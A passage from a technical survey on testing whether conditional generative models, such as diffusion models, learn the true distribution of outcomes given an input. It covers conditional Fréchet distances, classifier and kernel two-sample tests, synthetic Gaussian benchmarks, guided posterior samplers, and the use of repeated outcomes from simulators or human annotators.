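Soloveitchik, Diskin and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Frechet Inception Distance*, instead average the distance between the two conditional distributions over all inputs. Write ŷ for the model's sample, C_yx for the covariance between y and x, and C_y|x = C_y − C_yx C_x⁻¹ C_xy for the covariance of y that remains after a linear prediction from x. The conditional distance is the sum of three parts:

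- the difference in average outcome, ‖m_y − m_ŷ‖²
- the difference in how outcomes respond to the input, Tr[ (C_yx − C_ŷx) C_x⁻¹ (C_xy − C_xŷ) ]
- the difference in remaining spread, Tr[ C_y|x + C_ŷ|x − 2( C_y|x^½ C_ŷ|x C_y|x^½ )^½ ]

In the N(x,1) example, these parts are 0, 1 and 0.17 for the input-blind model. Soloveitchik and colleagues proved that the joint distance approaches the conditional one as α grows, and the example shows how much the choice of α matters:

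| Distance | Value for the input-blind model |
|---|---|
| FID | 0 |
| Joint, α = 1 | 0.40 |
| Joint, α = √2, the recommended value | 0.61 |
| Joint, α = 10 | 1.15 |
| Conditional | 1.17 |

One outcome per input suffices because the evaluator estimates the means and covariances from the whole set of pairs. Instead of requiring repeated outcomes for each input, the conditional formula assumes that the features are normally distributed, that their conditional mean is a linear function of the input's features, and that their conditional covariance is the same for every input. If these assumptions are wrong, the distance can be zero for a bad model. Suppose the true outcome follows N(0,1) at half of the inputs and N(0,4) at the other half. A model that ignores the input can still match the mean, the variance and the covariance with x, which is zero, so both the joint and the conditional distance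 are zero. The same can happen if x follows N(0,1) and the true outcome follows N(x²,1), because x and x² are then uncorrelated.

Soloveitchik and colleagues compared two image-to-image models on a rotation task with photographs of celebrities. MUNIT, which had trained on unpaired inputs and outcomes, produced realistic faces unrelated to the input. Its FID was better than that of PIX2PIX, which had trained on pairs (37.0 against 41.2), but its conditional distance was worse (91.8 against 62.4). On a task of turning outlines into shoes, a model that always gave the same output for a given input had a lower squared error than its random version (153 against 167) but a much worse conditional distance (45.8 against 26.6).

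However, when all the models had trained on pairs, the conditional distance and the FID usually behaved alike. DeVries and colleagues also found that their joint distance mostly ranked existing models in the same order as the FID, because the models differed mainly in image quality.

All these distances come out too high in finite samples, so even a perfect model has a distance above zero. The joint and conditional versions also need more data than the FID. Randomly swapping the truth and the sample within each pair, as before, shows what distances to expect from a perfect model. If the observed distance is no larger than these, the data show no difference in the means and covariances of the features, but the model could still be wrong in other ways.

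### Training a classifier to tell the pairs apart

A classifier two-sample test can look for differences of any kind between real and generated examples. The evaluator trains a network to tell the two apart and measures its accuracy on held-out examples. Accuracy clearly above 50% shows that the distributions differ. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab applied the test to generated images in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016), classifiers working on raw pixels were almost perfectly accurate, however good the images looked. The test can therefore reject every image model without showing which ones are close to the real distribution.

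If the classifier sees only the outcomes, an input-blind model passes. If it also sees the inputs, the best possible classifier assigns a pair (x, y) this probability of being real:

p(y|x) / ( p(y|x) + q(y|x) ).

The density of the inputs cancels because real and generated pairs have the same inputs. The probability is ½ everywhere only if q equals p. In the N(x,1) example, the best classifier would distinguish the input-blind model's pairs from real ones with 65% accuracy. If the model predicts N(x,0.8²) instead, the best classifier is right only 55% of the time, and showing that this is better than chance takes about 500 held-out pairs, half of them real.

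Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023), in *L-C2ST*, use the same classifier to check the model at one chosen input:

1. For each recorded input, draw one sample from the model. Train a classifier on the real and generated pairs.
2. At the input of interest, draw many samples from the model. No true outcome is necessary there.
3. Average the squared difference between the classifier's probability and ½ over these samples.
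4. Shuffle the labels, retrain the classifier and repeat the calculation many times. The p-value is the share of these runs with a larger result.

*CoLT* (2025) objects to classifier tests in general because they usually need balanced classes, and hence several true outcomes at the same input. That objection applies to a classifier trained at one input. Here, the real and generated pairs are balanced over the whole data set. The test relies on the classifier's ability to generalise instead of on repeated outcomes at each input, since the classifier has to learn the model's errors at one input from pairs at other inputs.

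How well this works depends on the problem. Linhart and colleagues compared their local test with a reference test that used many true draws at the chosen input, on two problems where slow sampling methods could supply those draws. With two-number inputs, the local test's statistic followed the reference test's closely. With eight-number inputs, it fell much faster than the reference test's as the model received more training data. The local test rejected the model less and less often, although the reference test still rejected it at least 90% of the time.

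The local test found errors in a model that inferred four parameters of a brain simulation from a series of 1,024 values, although rank histograms for the individual parameters showed nothing wrong. The errors grew as one parameter moved towards the ends of its range. Colouring the samples by the classifier's probabilities showed where the model assigned too much or too little probability.

Bansal, Chen and Scott (2025) explain in *Conformal C2ST* that a model can pass a classifier test because q equals p or because the classifier is too weak. Their method can detect more errors with a weak classifier because it uses the scores only for ranking. It ranks each generated pair's score among the scores of a fresh set of real pairs. If q equals p, the ranks are uniform whatever the classifier has learned, so false alarms stay at the chosen rate. In one example, they shifted the classifier's decision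 boundary far from the best position. The ordinary test lost its power, but the rank-based test was unaffected because the shift did not change the order of the scores. When they turned the boundary by 90 degrees, the scores carried no information about the error, and the rank-based test's power fell to the false-alarm rate of 5%.

Fresh real pairs for every comparison are easy to get from a simulator but not from recorded data. Bansal and colleagues therefore also give a version that needs no more data than the ordinary test. Neither version can detect an error that the classifier has not learned at all. In the fixed-rule world, a classifier that has seen no pair from the relevant cell cannot do better than chance.

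### Comparing errors at neighbouring inputs

Chattejee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2024), in *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors*, avoid training a classifier and instead use a kernel k, the same measure of similarity as in kernel scores. Take two inputs, u and v, with true outcomes y_u and y_v and model samples ŷ_u and ŷ_v, and compute

H = k(y_u, y_v) + k(ŷ_u, ŷ_v) − k(y_u, ŷ_v) − k(ŷ_u, y_v).

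H is positive on average if two true outcomes, and likewise two samples, are more alike than a true outcome and a sample. If u and v were the same input, the expected value of H would be a squared distance between p and q at that input. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, this distance is zero only if p and q are equal. Because the data contain no exact repeats of an input, the test pairs each input with its nearest neighbours and averages H over these pairs.

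The simplest kernel for a single number, k(a, b) = a·b, makes the method easier to follow, although it can only detect errors in the mean. In that case,

H = (y_u − ŷ_u)(y_v − ŷ_v).

For the input-blind model in the N(x,1) example, the expected value of H is the product of the two inputs. When the inputs are close together, this product is nearly x², which averages 1 over all inputs, whereas the product would average zero if the evaluator paired inputs at random. The test detects errors that point in the same direction at neighbouring inputs.

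If q equals p, the truth and the sample at each input are interchangeable, and the expected value of H is zero however far apart the inputs are, so distant neighbours do not bias the test towards false alarms. To get an exact false-alarm rate, Chatterjee and colleagues draw extra sets of samples from the model, recompute the statistic with each set in place of the true outcomes, and check whether the real statistic is extreme compared with these values. As few as 20 extra sets are enough for a test at the 5% level.

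They also proved that, with enough data, the test rejects any wrong model, provided that the inputs are continuous and have finitely many dimensions. This does not contradict the impossibility results, because the theorem does not specify how much data is enough. With a finite sample, the test can detect the model's errors only if they are similar at neighbouring inputs. In the fixed-rule world, the 50% model is too high by ½ in some cells and too low by ½ in others, so the products for neighbours in different cells cancel and the test does not reject the model. A failure to reject therefore means that any errors were too small to detect or differed too much between neighbours. The second is more likely when the inputs are whole weather maps.

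## Synthetic problems with a known answer

An evaluator who invents the data can write down p(y|x) and compare a model's distribution with it directly, at any input. Evaluators can use synthetic data to test either a score or a training method. In the experiments with nineteen planted errors, the evaluators knew what was wrong with each distribution and tested whether a score would detect it. To test a training method, an evaluator can train a model on one outcome per input, drawn from a known p(y|x), and measure how close the model's distribution comes to p(y|x).

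### A linear Gaussian problem

Suppose the outcome y is drawn from N(0,1), and the input x is y plus independent noise from N(0,1). By Bayes' rule, the density of y given x is proportional to

exp(−y²/2) · exp(−(x − y)²/2),

which, as a function of y, is proportional to exp(−(y − x/2)²). The true conditional distribution is therefore N(x/2, 1/2).

The simplest suitable model predicts N(wx + b, v), with w, b and v chosen to minimise the logarithmic score. With 1,000 pairs, the typical error is about 0.016 in w and 0.022 in v. No input occurs twice, but every pair helps to estimate the same three parameters. A neural network isn't restricted to the true linear mean and constant variance, so its predictions can be right at some inputs and wrong at others.

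To find such errors, the evaluator chooses some inputs, including rare ones, draws many samples at each and compares their mean and variance with x/2 and 1/2. One flawed model might respond too weakly to the input and predict N(0.4x, 0.52) everywhere. Another might be exact for inputs between −3 and 3, but keep its mean at −1.5 below that range and 1.5 above it.

| Model | Prediction at x = 4 | Coverage of 90% intervals at x = 4 | Coverage over all inputs | Average CRPS |
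|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | N(2, 0.5) | 90% | 90% | 0.399 |
| Weak response | N(1.6, 0.52) | 85% | 90% | 0.407 |
| Flat beyond ±3 | N(1.5, 0.5) | 82% | 89.9% | 0.400 |

With real data, the evaluator would have only the last two columns and would not know that the best possible CRPS is 0.399. Only about one input in 200 lies beyond ±4, so 1,000 held-out pairs would include about five such inputs. On the synthetic problem, a few hundred samples from the second model at x = 4 are enough to show that its mean there is 1.5 instead of 2.

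Checking inputs from the training set is also useful, because if the network has memorised its training pairs, its outputs there would have a variance near zero instead of 1/2.

### Ten simulated data sets

Chin, Jou and colleagues ran this kind of test on ten problems in *Generative and Nonparametric Approaches for Conditional Distribution Estimation* (2026). They compared a conditional diffusion model with an adversarially trained generator, two methods that build the density from a set of fixed curves, and an older method that compresses the input to one number. They trained each method on 5,000 inputs with one outcome each, then drew 2,000 samples at each of 2,000 new inputs and compared the samples with the true distribution for that input.

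The diffusion model did best on six of the ten problems. In the simplest one, the outcome is half the sum of the sines of four inputs, plus standard normal noise. The diffusion model's mean squared error was 0.028 for the conditional mean and 0.006 for the conditional standard deviation. If its distributions were otherwise normal, these errors would worsen the CRPS by only about 1.6%. Adding six inputs that have no effect on the outcome raised the mean squared error for the conditional mean to 0.069.

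The most revealing problem has a single input x and the outcome

y = exp( sin(20x + ε) ),

where x and ε both come from N(0,1). The true mean oscillates quickly, completing a cycle whenever x increases by 0.31. An input-blind model would have a mean squared error of 0.236 for the conditional mean. The results were:

| Method | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|
| Curves fitted with random forests | 0.113 |
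| Curves fitted with a neural network | 0.238 |
| Adversarial generator | 0.238 |
| Diffusion model | 0.239 |

The three neural methods learned nothing from the input about the mean. The random forests halved the error with the same number of pairs, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain this. Chin and colleagues suggest that larger networks would do better, which is plausible because the diffusion model's network had only two hidden layers, of 50 and 25 units. But on real data, an evaluator would not know there was an oscillation to find. The neural methods' CRPS would be close to that of the pooled distribution, as it would also be if x were uninformative.

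### Separating the network from the sampler

A diffusion model can fail in the network, which estimates the gradient of the log-density, or in the sampler, which uses that gradient to turn noise into data. When the data are Gaussian, the gradient has a formula, so the evaluator can run the sampler without the network.

*Diffusion models for Gaussian distributions* (Pierret and Galerne, 2024) used this to measure each source of error in Wasserstein-2 distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance by which samples from one distribution would have to move to match the other. Its first example was a normal distribution with the same covariances as CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Using the exact gradient, a standard random sampler had an error of 4.78 with 50 steps and 0.16 with 1,000. Starting from pure noise instead of the slightly different distribution that the theory requires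 had almost no effect on this sampler.

They then trained a network on normally distributed textures of 256 by 256 pixels, with newly generated images at each of 1.3 million training steps. Both samplers used 1,000 steps:

| Sampler | Error with exact gradient | Error with learned gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Random (Euler–Maruyama) | 5.16 | 15.6 |
| Deterministic (Heun) | 3.73 | 56.7 |

The network was by far the largest source of error, even though it had unlimited data and a Gaussian target. Using it also reversed the ranking of the samplers. Pierret and Galerne suggest that the noise added at each random step dampens accumulated errors. The figures for the learned gradient are underestimates because the calculation assumes that the generated images are normally distributed. These models had no input, but a conditional diffusion model also combines a network with a sampler.

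### Samplers that add the input afterwards

Many methods for inverse problems train a diffusion model on outcomes alone and use the input, a measurement x, only during sampling. At each step, the sampler moves the noisy outcome towards values that agree with x. The correct strength of this adjustment is usually unknown. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) approximates it by estimating the clean outcome from the noisy one and treating the estimate as exact.

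In the linear Gaussian problem, let a be the share of the noisy outcome's variance that comes from the clean outcome y, so that a rises from 0 to 1 during sampling. The best estimate of y from the noisy outcome has an error variance of 1 − a. Given the noisy outcome, the measurement therefore has a variance of 1 + (1 − a), where the 1 is measurement noise and the 1 − a is uncertainty about y. DPS leaves out the uncertainty about y and uses a variance of 1, so at the start of sampling, when a is near 0, it pulls towards the measurement twice as hard as it should.

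Practitioners multiply the pull by a guidance weight λ, where λ = 1 is the natural choice. With exact gradients and very small steps, solving the equations for the mean and variance shows that DPS samples from

N( (1 − e^(−λ))·x, (1 − e^(−2λ))/(2λ) ).

| Guidance weight | Mean at x = 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 2.00 | 0.500 |
| λ = 1 | 2.53 | 0.432 |
| λ = 0.80 | 2.20 | 0.500 |
| λ = 0.69 | 2.00 | 0.541 |

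With the natural weight, the mean of the DPS samples responds too strongly to the input, and their variance is too small. A smaller weight can correct either error, but no single weight corrects both.

The error is worse when the measurement is precise. In *Exact Evaluation of the Accuracy of Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems*, Pierret (2025) tested samplers on a two-dimensional normal distribution with one coordinate measured, using noise with a standard deviation of 10/255. If the measured coordinate has variance 1, DPS's initial pull towards the measurement is about 650 times too strong. DPS was unstable at its natural weight, so the test used a reduced weight of 0.2. Even then, its Wasserstein-2 error exceeded 10 during sampling, compared with 0.01 to 0.1 for the competing method ΠGDM and 0.001 to 0.01 for a sampler that used the exact Gaussian formula. The errors of DPS and ΠGDM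 shrank towards the end of sampling, but both methods finished with some bias.

The ranking may not hold for images. Pierret and Galerne's poster on the same work shows deblurred textures. In it, they rank DPS ahead of ΠGDM on Wasserstein error but still describe DPS samples as biased.

A normal distribution has only one peak, so these tests can't show whether a sampler finds every peak, and evaluators use mixtures of normal distributions for that. If the measurement is linear and has normal noise, the true conditional distribution is also a mixture, in which each component's weight is proportional to its original weight times the measurement's probability density under that component. *Benchmarking Diffusion Annealing-Based Bayesian Inverse Problem Solvers* (2025) uses such mixtures in ten dimensions. In a similar test, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that some samplers missed the weaker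 peak and some covered only a small part of a peak, even though most of the samples were plausible solutions.

Zach, Haouchat and Unser (2025), in *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms*, extended the approach to non-Gaussian signals. The reference samples come from Gibbs sampling, a slow method that updates one group of unknowns at a time. Gibbs sampling can also replace the network inside the diffusion sampler, which isolates the error caused by approximating the term that moves samples towards agreement with the measurement.

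### Reference answers from long computations

Most scientific simulators give no formula for p(y|x), but a slow algorithm can often draw samples from it. Lueckmann and co-authors built a widely used benchmark on such samples in *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021). It has ten problems, with ten inputs for each and 10,000 reference samples per input. Neural methods generally did better than older simulation-based ones, but no algorithm was best on every problem, and even the best left clear room for improvement.

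In *A Trust Crisis in Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans and co-authors then asked whether such methods were overconfident. They measured average coverage on simulated pairs, which requires no reference samples, and found that every algorithm they tested could produce distributions that were too narrow. Combining several trained networks made the results more reliable.

The problem had not gone away by 2026. Yao and colleagues tested eight methods on four physical problems, comparing the mean and standard deviation at each point of a map with those of the reference samples. The table shows the method that did best on each problem, which in every case had the lowest error for both quantities:

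| Problem: infer … from … | Best method | Error in the mean | Error in the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock permeability from a few pressure readings | DDIS | 6.2% | 41.3% |
| A source from a few readings of its field | DDIS | 14.1% | 30.7% |
| Permeability at a carbon storage site from wells | FunDPS | 14.2% | 29.5% |
| Material structure from coarse optical images | ES-MDA | 12.5% | 20.1% |

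DDIS and FunDPS are guided diffusion models, and ES-MDA is a classical method from reservoir engineering. On the first two problems, the diffusion models' samples mostly had too little spread. When Yao and colleagues varied the guidance weight, the best weight for the mean differed from the best weight for the standard deviation, as in the linear Gaussian example.

Some of the error comes from the reference. For the problems that use rejection sampling, Yao and colleagues kept 100 candidates per input. A standard deviation estimated from 100 independent normal draws is typically off by about 7%, and by more if the draws have unequal weights, so even a perfect method would show some error. This error is still much smaller than the errors in the table. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026) point out in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* that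 reference methods require a lot of computation and can fail to converge.

The usual comparison with a single true outcome would have been misleading without the reference samples. Yao and colleagues trained one of the diffusion methods on narrower and wider ranges of possible sources, then scored it by its distance from a single reference sample. Going from the narrowest range to the widest reduced this distance from 0.42 to 0.30, but the error in the standard deviation rose from 32% to 37%.

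### From synthetic to real data

A good result on a synthetic problem shows that a method can learn p(y|x) under the conditions of the test, but not that a particular model trained on other data has done so. The conditions are often favourable, with simple noise, few dimensions and as many training pairs as the evaluator wants. Results also don't carry over reliably from one synthetic problem to another. ES-MDA had the lowest error in the standard deviation on the optical problem, at 20%, but its error was 175% on the first permeability problem.

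A failure on a synthetic problem is a better guide to real data when we know its cause. With photographs, as in the Gaussian problem, DPS treats an uncertain estimate as exact, although the size of the resulting error may differ. The failure on the oscillating problem is less informative because it may be due to the small networks rather than to diffusion models in general.

The synthetic outcomes may also come from the wrong population. Suppose a model learns the linear Gaussian problem perfectly, with y drawn from N(0,1), but real outcomes follow N(0,4). The correct conditional distribution for real data is then N(0.8x, 0.8), but the model still predicts N(x/2, 1/2). Its 90% intervals contain the real outcome only 70% of the time overall, and 48% of the time at x = 4. Tests on new synthetic pairs would miss this error because those pairs also have y drawn from N(0,1).

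In *Tackling the Problem of Distributional Shifts*, Missael Barco, Adam and colleagues (2024) showed this with distorted images of distant galaxies. A model trained on elliptical galaxies gave a biased reconstruction of a spiral one. They reduced the bias by repeatedly reconstructing many observed galaxies and retraining the model on the reconstructions.

Real inputs can sometimes reveal the mismatch without any true outcomes. In the Gaussian example, the inputs have a variance of 2 in the synthetic data and 5 in the real data, so a few dozen real inputs would usually be enough to detect the difference. In *Inverse Problems Conditioned on Observation Ensembles*, Huan, Pazos and colleagues (2026) train a model to use this kind of information. The training data consist of many data sets with the same measurement process but different populations of outcomes. The model receives the input of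 interest together with a learned summary of a set of inputs from the same population.

A model given only the single input would learn an average over the training populations. If half of the training pairs came from the N(0,1) population and half from N(0,4), its mean at x = 4 would be about 3.05, but the correct value is 2 for the first population and 3.2 for the second. Huan and colleagues report that using the set of inputs improves results on imaging, particle physics and seismic problems, and helps somewhat with populations absent from training.

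Synthetic problems also show that a model can recover the right population without giving the right answer for each input. In the original Gaussian problem, if a model predicts N(−x/2, 1/2), its mean moves in the wrong direction as x changes, but its samples pooled over all inputs still follow N(0,1) exactly.

Some mismatches cannot be detected from the inputs. *When the Prior Is Wrong* (2026) includes a test with 1,000 unknown numbers and 250 measurements. If the assumed population is wrong only in directions that do not affect the measurements, the measurements have the same distribution as they would if it were correct. True outcomes would reveal the error, but problems such as black hole imaging have none.

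If the population and the measurement process are both known, the evaluator can test the trained model itself on a real input. Dax and colleagues describe how to do this with importance sampling. Each sample y from the model gets the weight

p(x|y) · p(y) / q(y|x),

which is constant if q is correct. Uneven weights reduce the effective number of samples. In the Gaussian problem, a model with 20% too little spread would have an effective sample size of 83% of the actual one. The method requires the model's density, and it can miss a group of outcomes that the model never generates. Dax and colleagues consider that unlikely when the effective sample size is large, because the usual training objective heavily penalises leaving out possible outcomes.

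### Treating a fitted generator as the truth

A compromise between invented and real data is to fit a generator to the real pairs and then treat its distribution as p(y|x):

1. Train a generator on the real pairs.
2. For each real input, draw one outcome from the generator. These pairs are the new training data.
3. Train the model under test on them.
4. Draw many outcomes from both the generator and the model at chosen inputs, and compare them.

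This keeps the real inputs, the real number of pairs and the size of the real outcomes. It also lets the evaluator check which scores would detect the model's errors with that much data. Marcotte and colleagues ran this kind of check by treating forecasts for a network of solar plants as the truth and adding errors to them.

The relevance of a synthetic test to real data depends on how much of the real structure the generator preserves. Pierret and Galerne's CIFAR-10 distribution, a simple generator, has the covariances of real photographs, but its samples have no recognisable structure, so sampling from it accurately is no evidence that a model can generate photographs.

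A neural generator can preserve much more, but it may have the same weaknesses as the model under test. In the oscillating problem, a diffusion model fitted to the real pairs would have removed nearly all of the mean's dependence on x. A second diffusion model trained on its output would then easily match that output, and the method would pass the test despite having missed the main pattern in the original data. A different type of generator reduces this risk. Here, random forests would have retained part of the oscillation, and the diffusion model would probably have failed to reproduce it.

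## Several true outcomes for the same input

An evaluator who has two true outcomes for the same input can compare them with each other as well as with the model's samples. These comparisons let the evaluator separate the randomness of the outcome from the model's error.

### What a second outcome adds

Let y₁ and y₂ be independent draws from p(y|x) at one input, with true mean μ and variance σ², and let m be the mean of the model's distribution. Then

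E[ (y₁ − y₂)²/2 ] = σ²

E[ (y₁ − m)(y₂ − m) ] = (μ − m)².

The first equation holds because y₁ − y₂ has mean zero and variance 2σ². The second holds because the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values. With a single outcome, the evaluator has only (y − m)². Its expected value is σ² + (μ − m)², and the evaluator cannot tell how much of that sum is noise.

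In the N(x,1) example, the input-blind model's mean is always 0. Suppose the two outcomes at x = 2 are 1.2 and 3.0.

- Half the squared difference is 1.8²/2 = 1.62, and the true variance is 1.
- The product is 1.2 × 3.0 = 3.6, and the true squared error of the model's mean is 4.
- The two add up to 5.22, which is the average of the squared errors 1.44 and 9.

One pair gives only a rough estimate, which can even be negative, so the evaluator averages the product over many inputs. Errors of opposite sign at different inputs do not cancel, because each product has a non-negative expected value. The nearest-neighbour kernel test used the same product for outcomes at two nearby inputs, but with true repeats the evaluator does not need to assume smoothness. If a model's mean is typically wrong by 0.3 standard deviations, in either direction, about 800 pairs are enough to detect this with 80% power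 at the 5% level.

A second outcome also provides the missing baseline for the CRPS. The best attainable expected score at an input, ∫G(1 − G) dz, equals ½E|y₁ − y₂|. Averaging the model's CRPS over both outcomes and subtracting ½|y₁ − y₂| therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the excess, ∫(F − G)² dz. This estimate averages 0.234 for the input-blind model and zero for the true distribution. The same subtraction works for the energy score, with the distance between two whole maps in place of |y₁ − y₂|.

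This estimate is noisy when the excess is small. Detecting a spread that is 20% too small takes about 16,000 pairs. Comparing (y₁ − y₂)²/2 with the model's variance takes only about 60 pairs if the outcomes are normally distributed, but a model can pass that comparison even if its distribution is too wide at some inputs and too narrow at others. Four outcomes per input make such errors detectable. Each of the two pairs they form gives an independent estimate of the error in the variance, and the expected value of the product of these estimates is the squared error.

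This requires the outcomes to be independent given x. If they share a random influence of variance c that is not part of x, half the squared difference averages σ² − c and the product averages (μ − m)² + c, so the model appears worse than it is. Some problems have no true repeats. For example, rescanning an MRI patient produces new measurements of the same anatomy, but a true repeat would be a different patient with identical measurements.

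### Predicting pairs

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trains models to predict two true outcomes, y₁ and y₂, for each input x, with y₁ visible while the model predicts y₂. If the model already knows p(y|x), seeing y₁ doesn't help it predict y₂. If it confuses inputs with different distributions, y₁ helps by indicating which kind of input this is.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast. Either every X-ray that gets this prediction is ambiguous, or half of them clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it is not. As with the coin-flip and fixed-rule worlds, telling the two cases apart requires a second doctor's independent label for each X-ray.

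The amount by which the prediction changes measures the error. Among inputs that the model cannot tell apart, let P be the true probability of a yes, which varies from input to input. Two independent outcomes are both yes with probability E[P²], so a calibrated pair model satisfies

(chance of yes) × (chance of a second yes after a first − chance of yes) = E[P²] − (E[P])²,

which is the variance of P. For the X-rays, this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 in the first case and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 in the second, where the true probability is always 0.5 away from the prediction.

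Johnson and colleagues proved that calibration on pairs is equivalent to reporting correct averages and covariances for the true probabilities in each such group. So if the reported variance is V, the true probability is within √(V/0.05) of the prediction for at least 95% of inputs. With V = 0.0005, this bound is 10 percentage points.

Real models are not perfectly calibrated, so for yes-or-no outcomes the paper also gives a correction that makes no assumptions about p. The correction averages the products (y₁ − m)(y₂ − m), each divided by the model's reported variance, over held-out pairs, then widens the intervals using an upper confidence limit for that average. Barber's impossibility theorem does not apply because there are two outcomes per input. The guarantee still holds only on average over inputs, and the demonstration used a million pairs.

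They tested pair prediction on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with labels from at least 50 people each. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. A harder version had extra classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares each method's estimate of its own squared error with the actual error, summed over the classes:

| Method | Estimated | Actual | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
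|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, network with a Gaussian-process layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The eight networks agreed with each other just as closely on the harder version, although their error nearly tripled. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they have learned p(y|x).

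Longer outcomes were more difficult. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on randomly chosen true statements about the digits of π. They divided the probability the model gave each statement it generated by the probability it gave the same statement after seeing it. For a calibrated model, this ratio is at most 1, and the share of generated statements that are false is at most one minus the average ratio. This limit generally held, but the ratio sometimes exceeded 1 and was about 10,000 or more for a few malformed statements.

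Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) extended the method to real-valued outcomes in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*. The covariance between the two predicted outcomes then equals the variance of the true mean among inputs the model can't tell apart. They also proved that entering each outcome twice does not work for a data set with one outcome per input, because the covariance then includes the noise.

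They took their repeated outcomes from ten-second wind tunnel recordings of the forces on a wing, one for each combination of wing angle and wind speed. From each recording, they drew 250 readings at random as first outcomes and 250 as second ones. At a wind speed below any in the training data, the average size of the covariance was 13 times as large as on the training data. The theory does not guarantee a correct value there, but the increase was a useful warning. Readings from one run share any error in setting the angle or the wind speed, so they may vary less than readings from separate experiments would.

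Two outcomes per input determine the variance of P but not its whole distribution. Suppose P is 0.25 for half of the inputs and 0.75 for the rest. Two outcomes then agree 62.5% of the time, just as they would if P were 0 for an eighth of the inputs, 1 for another eighth and 0.5 for the others. Four outcomes all agree 32.0% of the time in the first case and 34.4% in the second. In general, as Ahdritz and colleagues show, k outcomes per input determine the first k moments of P. On CIFAR-10H, using more than two labels per input clearly improved their estimates of how much people disagree. But the amount of data their method needs grows like the number of possible labels to the power k.

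Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, studied how accurately a model's reported probability and variance can be checked using n inputs with two yes-or-no outcomes each. Without some restriction, the worst-case error need not shrink as n grows. If the model adds a small amount of random noise to both reported numbers, the error shrinks roughly like 1/√n, and no method can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a condition stated in terms of single outcomes: among inputs with the same reported distribution for P, the event must occur at a rate equal to that distribution's mean. This condition does not check the reported variance.

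### Rerunning a simulator

A simulator can supply thousands of outcomes for one input. Molinaro, Lanthaler and colleagues (2024) used this in *Generative AI for fast and accurate statistical computation of fluids* to test GenCFD, a diffusion model for turbulent flows. The training data contained only one simulated flow for each starting condition. For the test, they slightly perturbed one starting condition in many ways, ran the solver from each version, and compared the resulting flows with GenCFD's samples.

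The table gives the relative error in the standard deviation across the flow. The last column is for a network of the same architecture, trained to minimise squared error and run from perturbed inputs.

| Flow | GenCFD | Squared-error network |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor–Green vortex (decaying whirls) | 5–6% | 81–88% |
| Cylindrical shear flow | 11% | 56–66% |
| Shock wave hitting a dense cloud | 20–38% | 98–99% |
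| Jet from a nozzle | 21–26% | 85–94% |
| Air near the ground on a summer day | 6–9% | 81–83% |

The ranges cover the three velocity components and, for the shock wave, also density and pressure. These results are direct evidence that a model can learn approximately the right spread from one outcome per input. But the accuracy varies even within one problem. GenCFD's error was 23–25% at an earlier time, before the Taylor–Green vortex had become turbulent. The standard deviation is computed separately at each point, so it does not test the dependence between points.

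Reruns can be slow. One Taylor–Green simulation took about 11 seconds on a graphics processor, but one nozzle simulation took 20 minutes. At that rate, a thousand reruns of a single nozzle input would take about two weeks.

A more basic difficulty is that the solver is deterministic, so the spread comes entirely from the perturbations. For the first three flows in the table, Molinaro and colleagues made the perturbations proportional to the spacing of the solver's grid. For the air near the ground, they changed the random seed that starts the convection. If the flow is chaotic and runs for long enough, the size of the perturbation may hardly matter, but over short periods a smaller perturbation produces a narrower "true" distribution.

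In a toy problem from the same paper, the outcome is a smooth function of x plus a zigzag between −1 and 1. A diffusion model learns the zigzag when it is slow, but when it is very fast, the model returns a uniform distribution from 1 below the smooth function to 1 above it. This output is wrong if the evaluator repeats x exactly, because the true distribution is then a single value, but right if the evaluator perturbs x by at least one full zigzag, because the true distribution is then uniform. The perturbation should therefore reflect what the model's input leaves unspecified, as when Spitzer and colleagues varied the fine detail missing from their coarse starting state.

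Climate scientists also rerun models from nearly identical states. For the CESM Large Ensemble, Kay and colleagues (2015) ran one climate model 30 times with the same greenhouse gases and other external influences, changing the initial air temperature by about the size of a rounding error. An evaluator can treat each run in turn as the truth and score the other 29 against it, which shows how well a perfect ensemble would score on the same number of correlated days. But the runs have completely different weather within weeks, so on a given date they share the season and external influences but not the coarse weather map. Getting several outcomes for the same coarse map would require rerunning a regional model with the same weather at its edges.

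Even a well-chosen set of reruns tests only whether the model has learned the simulator's distribution. If the simulator produces too little heavy rain, a model that has learned its distribution perfectly will also produce too little.

### Several answers from people

When the outcome is a judgement or a choice, several people can each supply one for the same input. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items in ChaosNLI. For most items, people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the rest, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. The best language models of the time did not reproduce the distribution of answers. They were almost always right on items where people agreed, but barely better than chance where people disagreed.

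For text, *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) used a dataset in which about 40 people had guessed the next word at each of roughly 2,700 points in short passages. GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT all matched the variety of human guesses poorly. Because 40 guesses are a small sample when many words are possible, two random halves of the same group would also differ. A model's distance from the human guesses is therefore better compared with the distance between two such halves than with zero.

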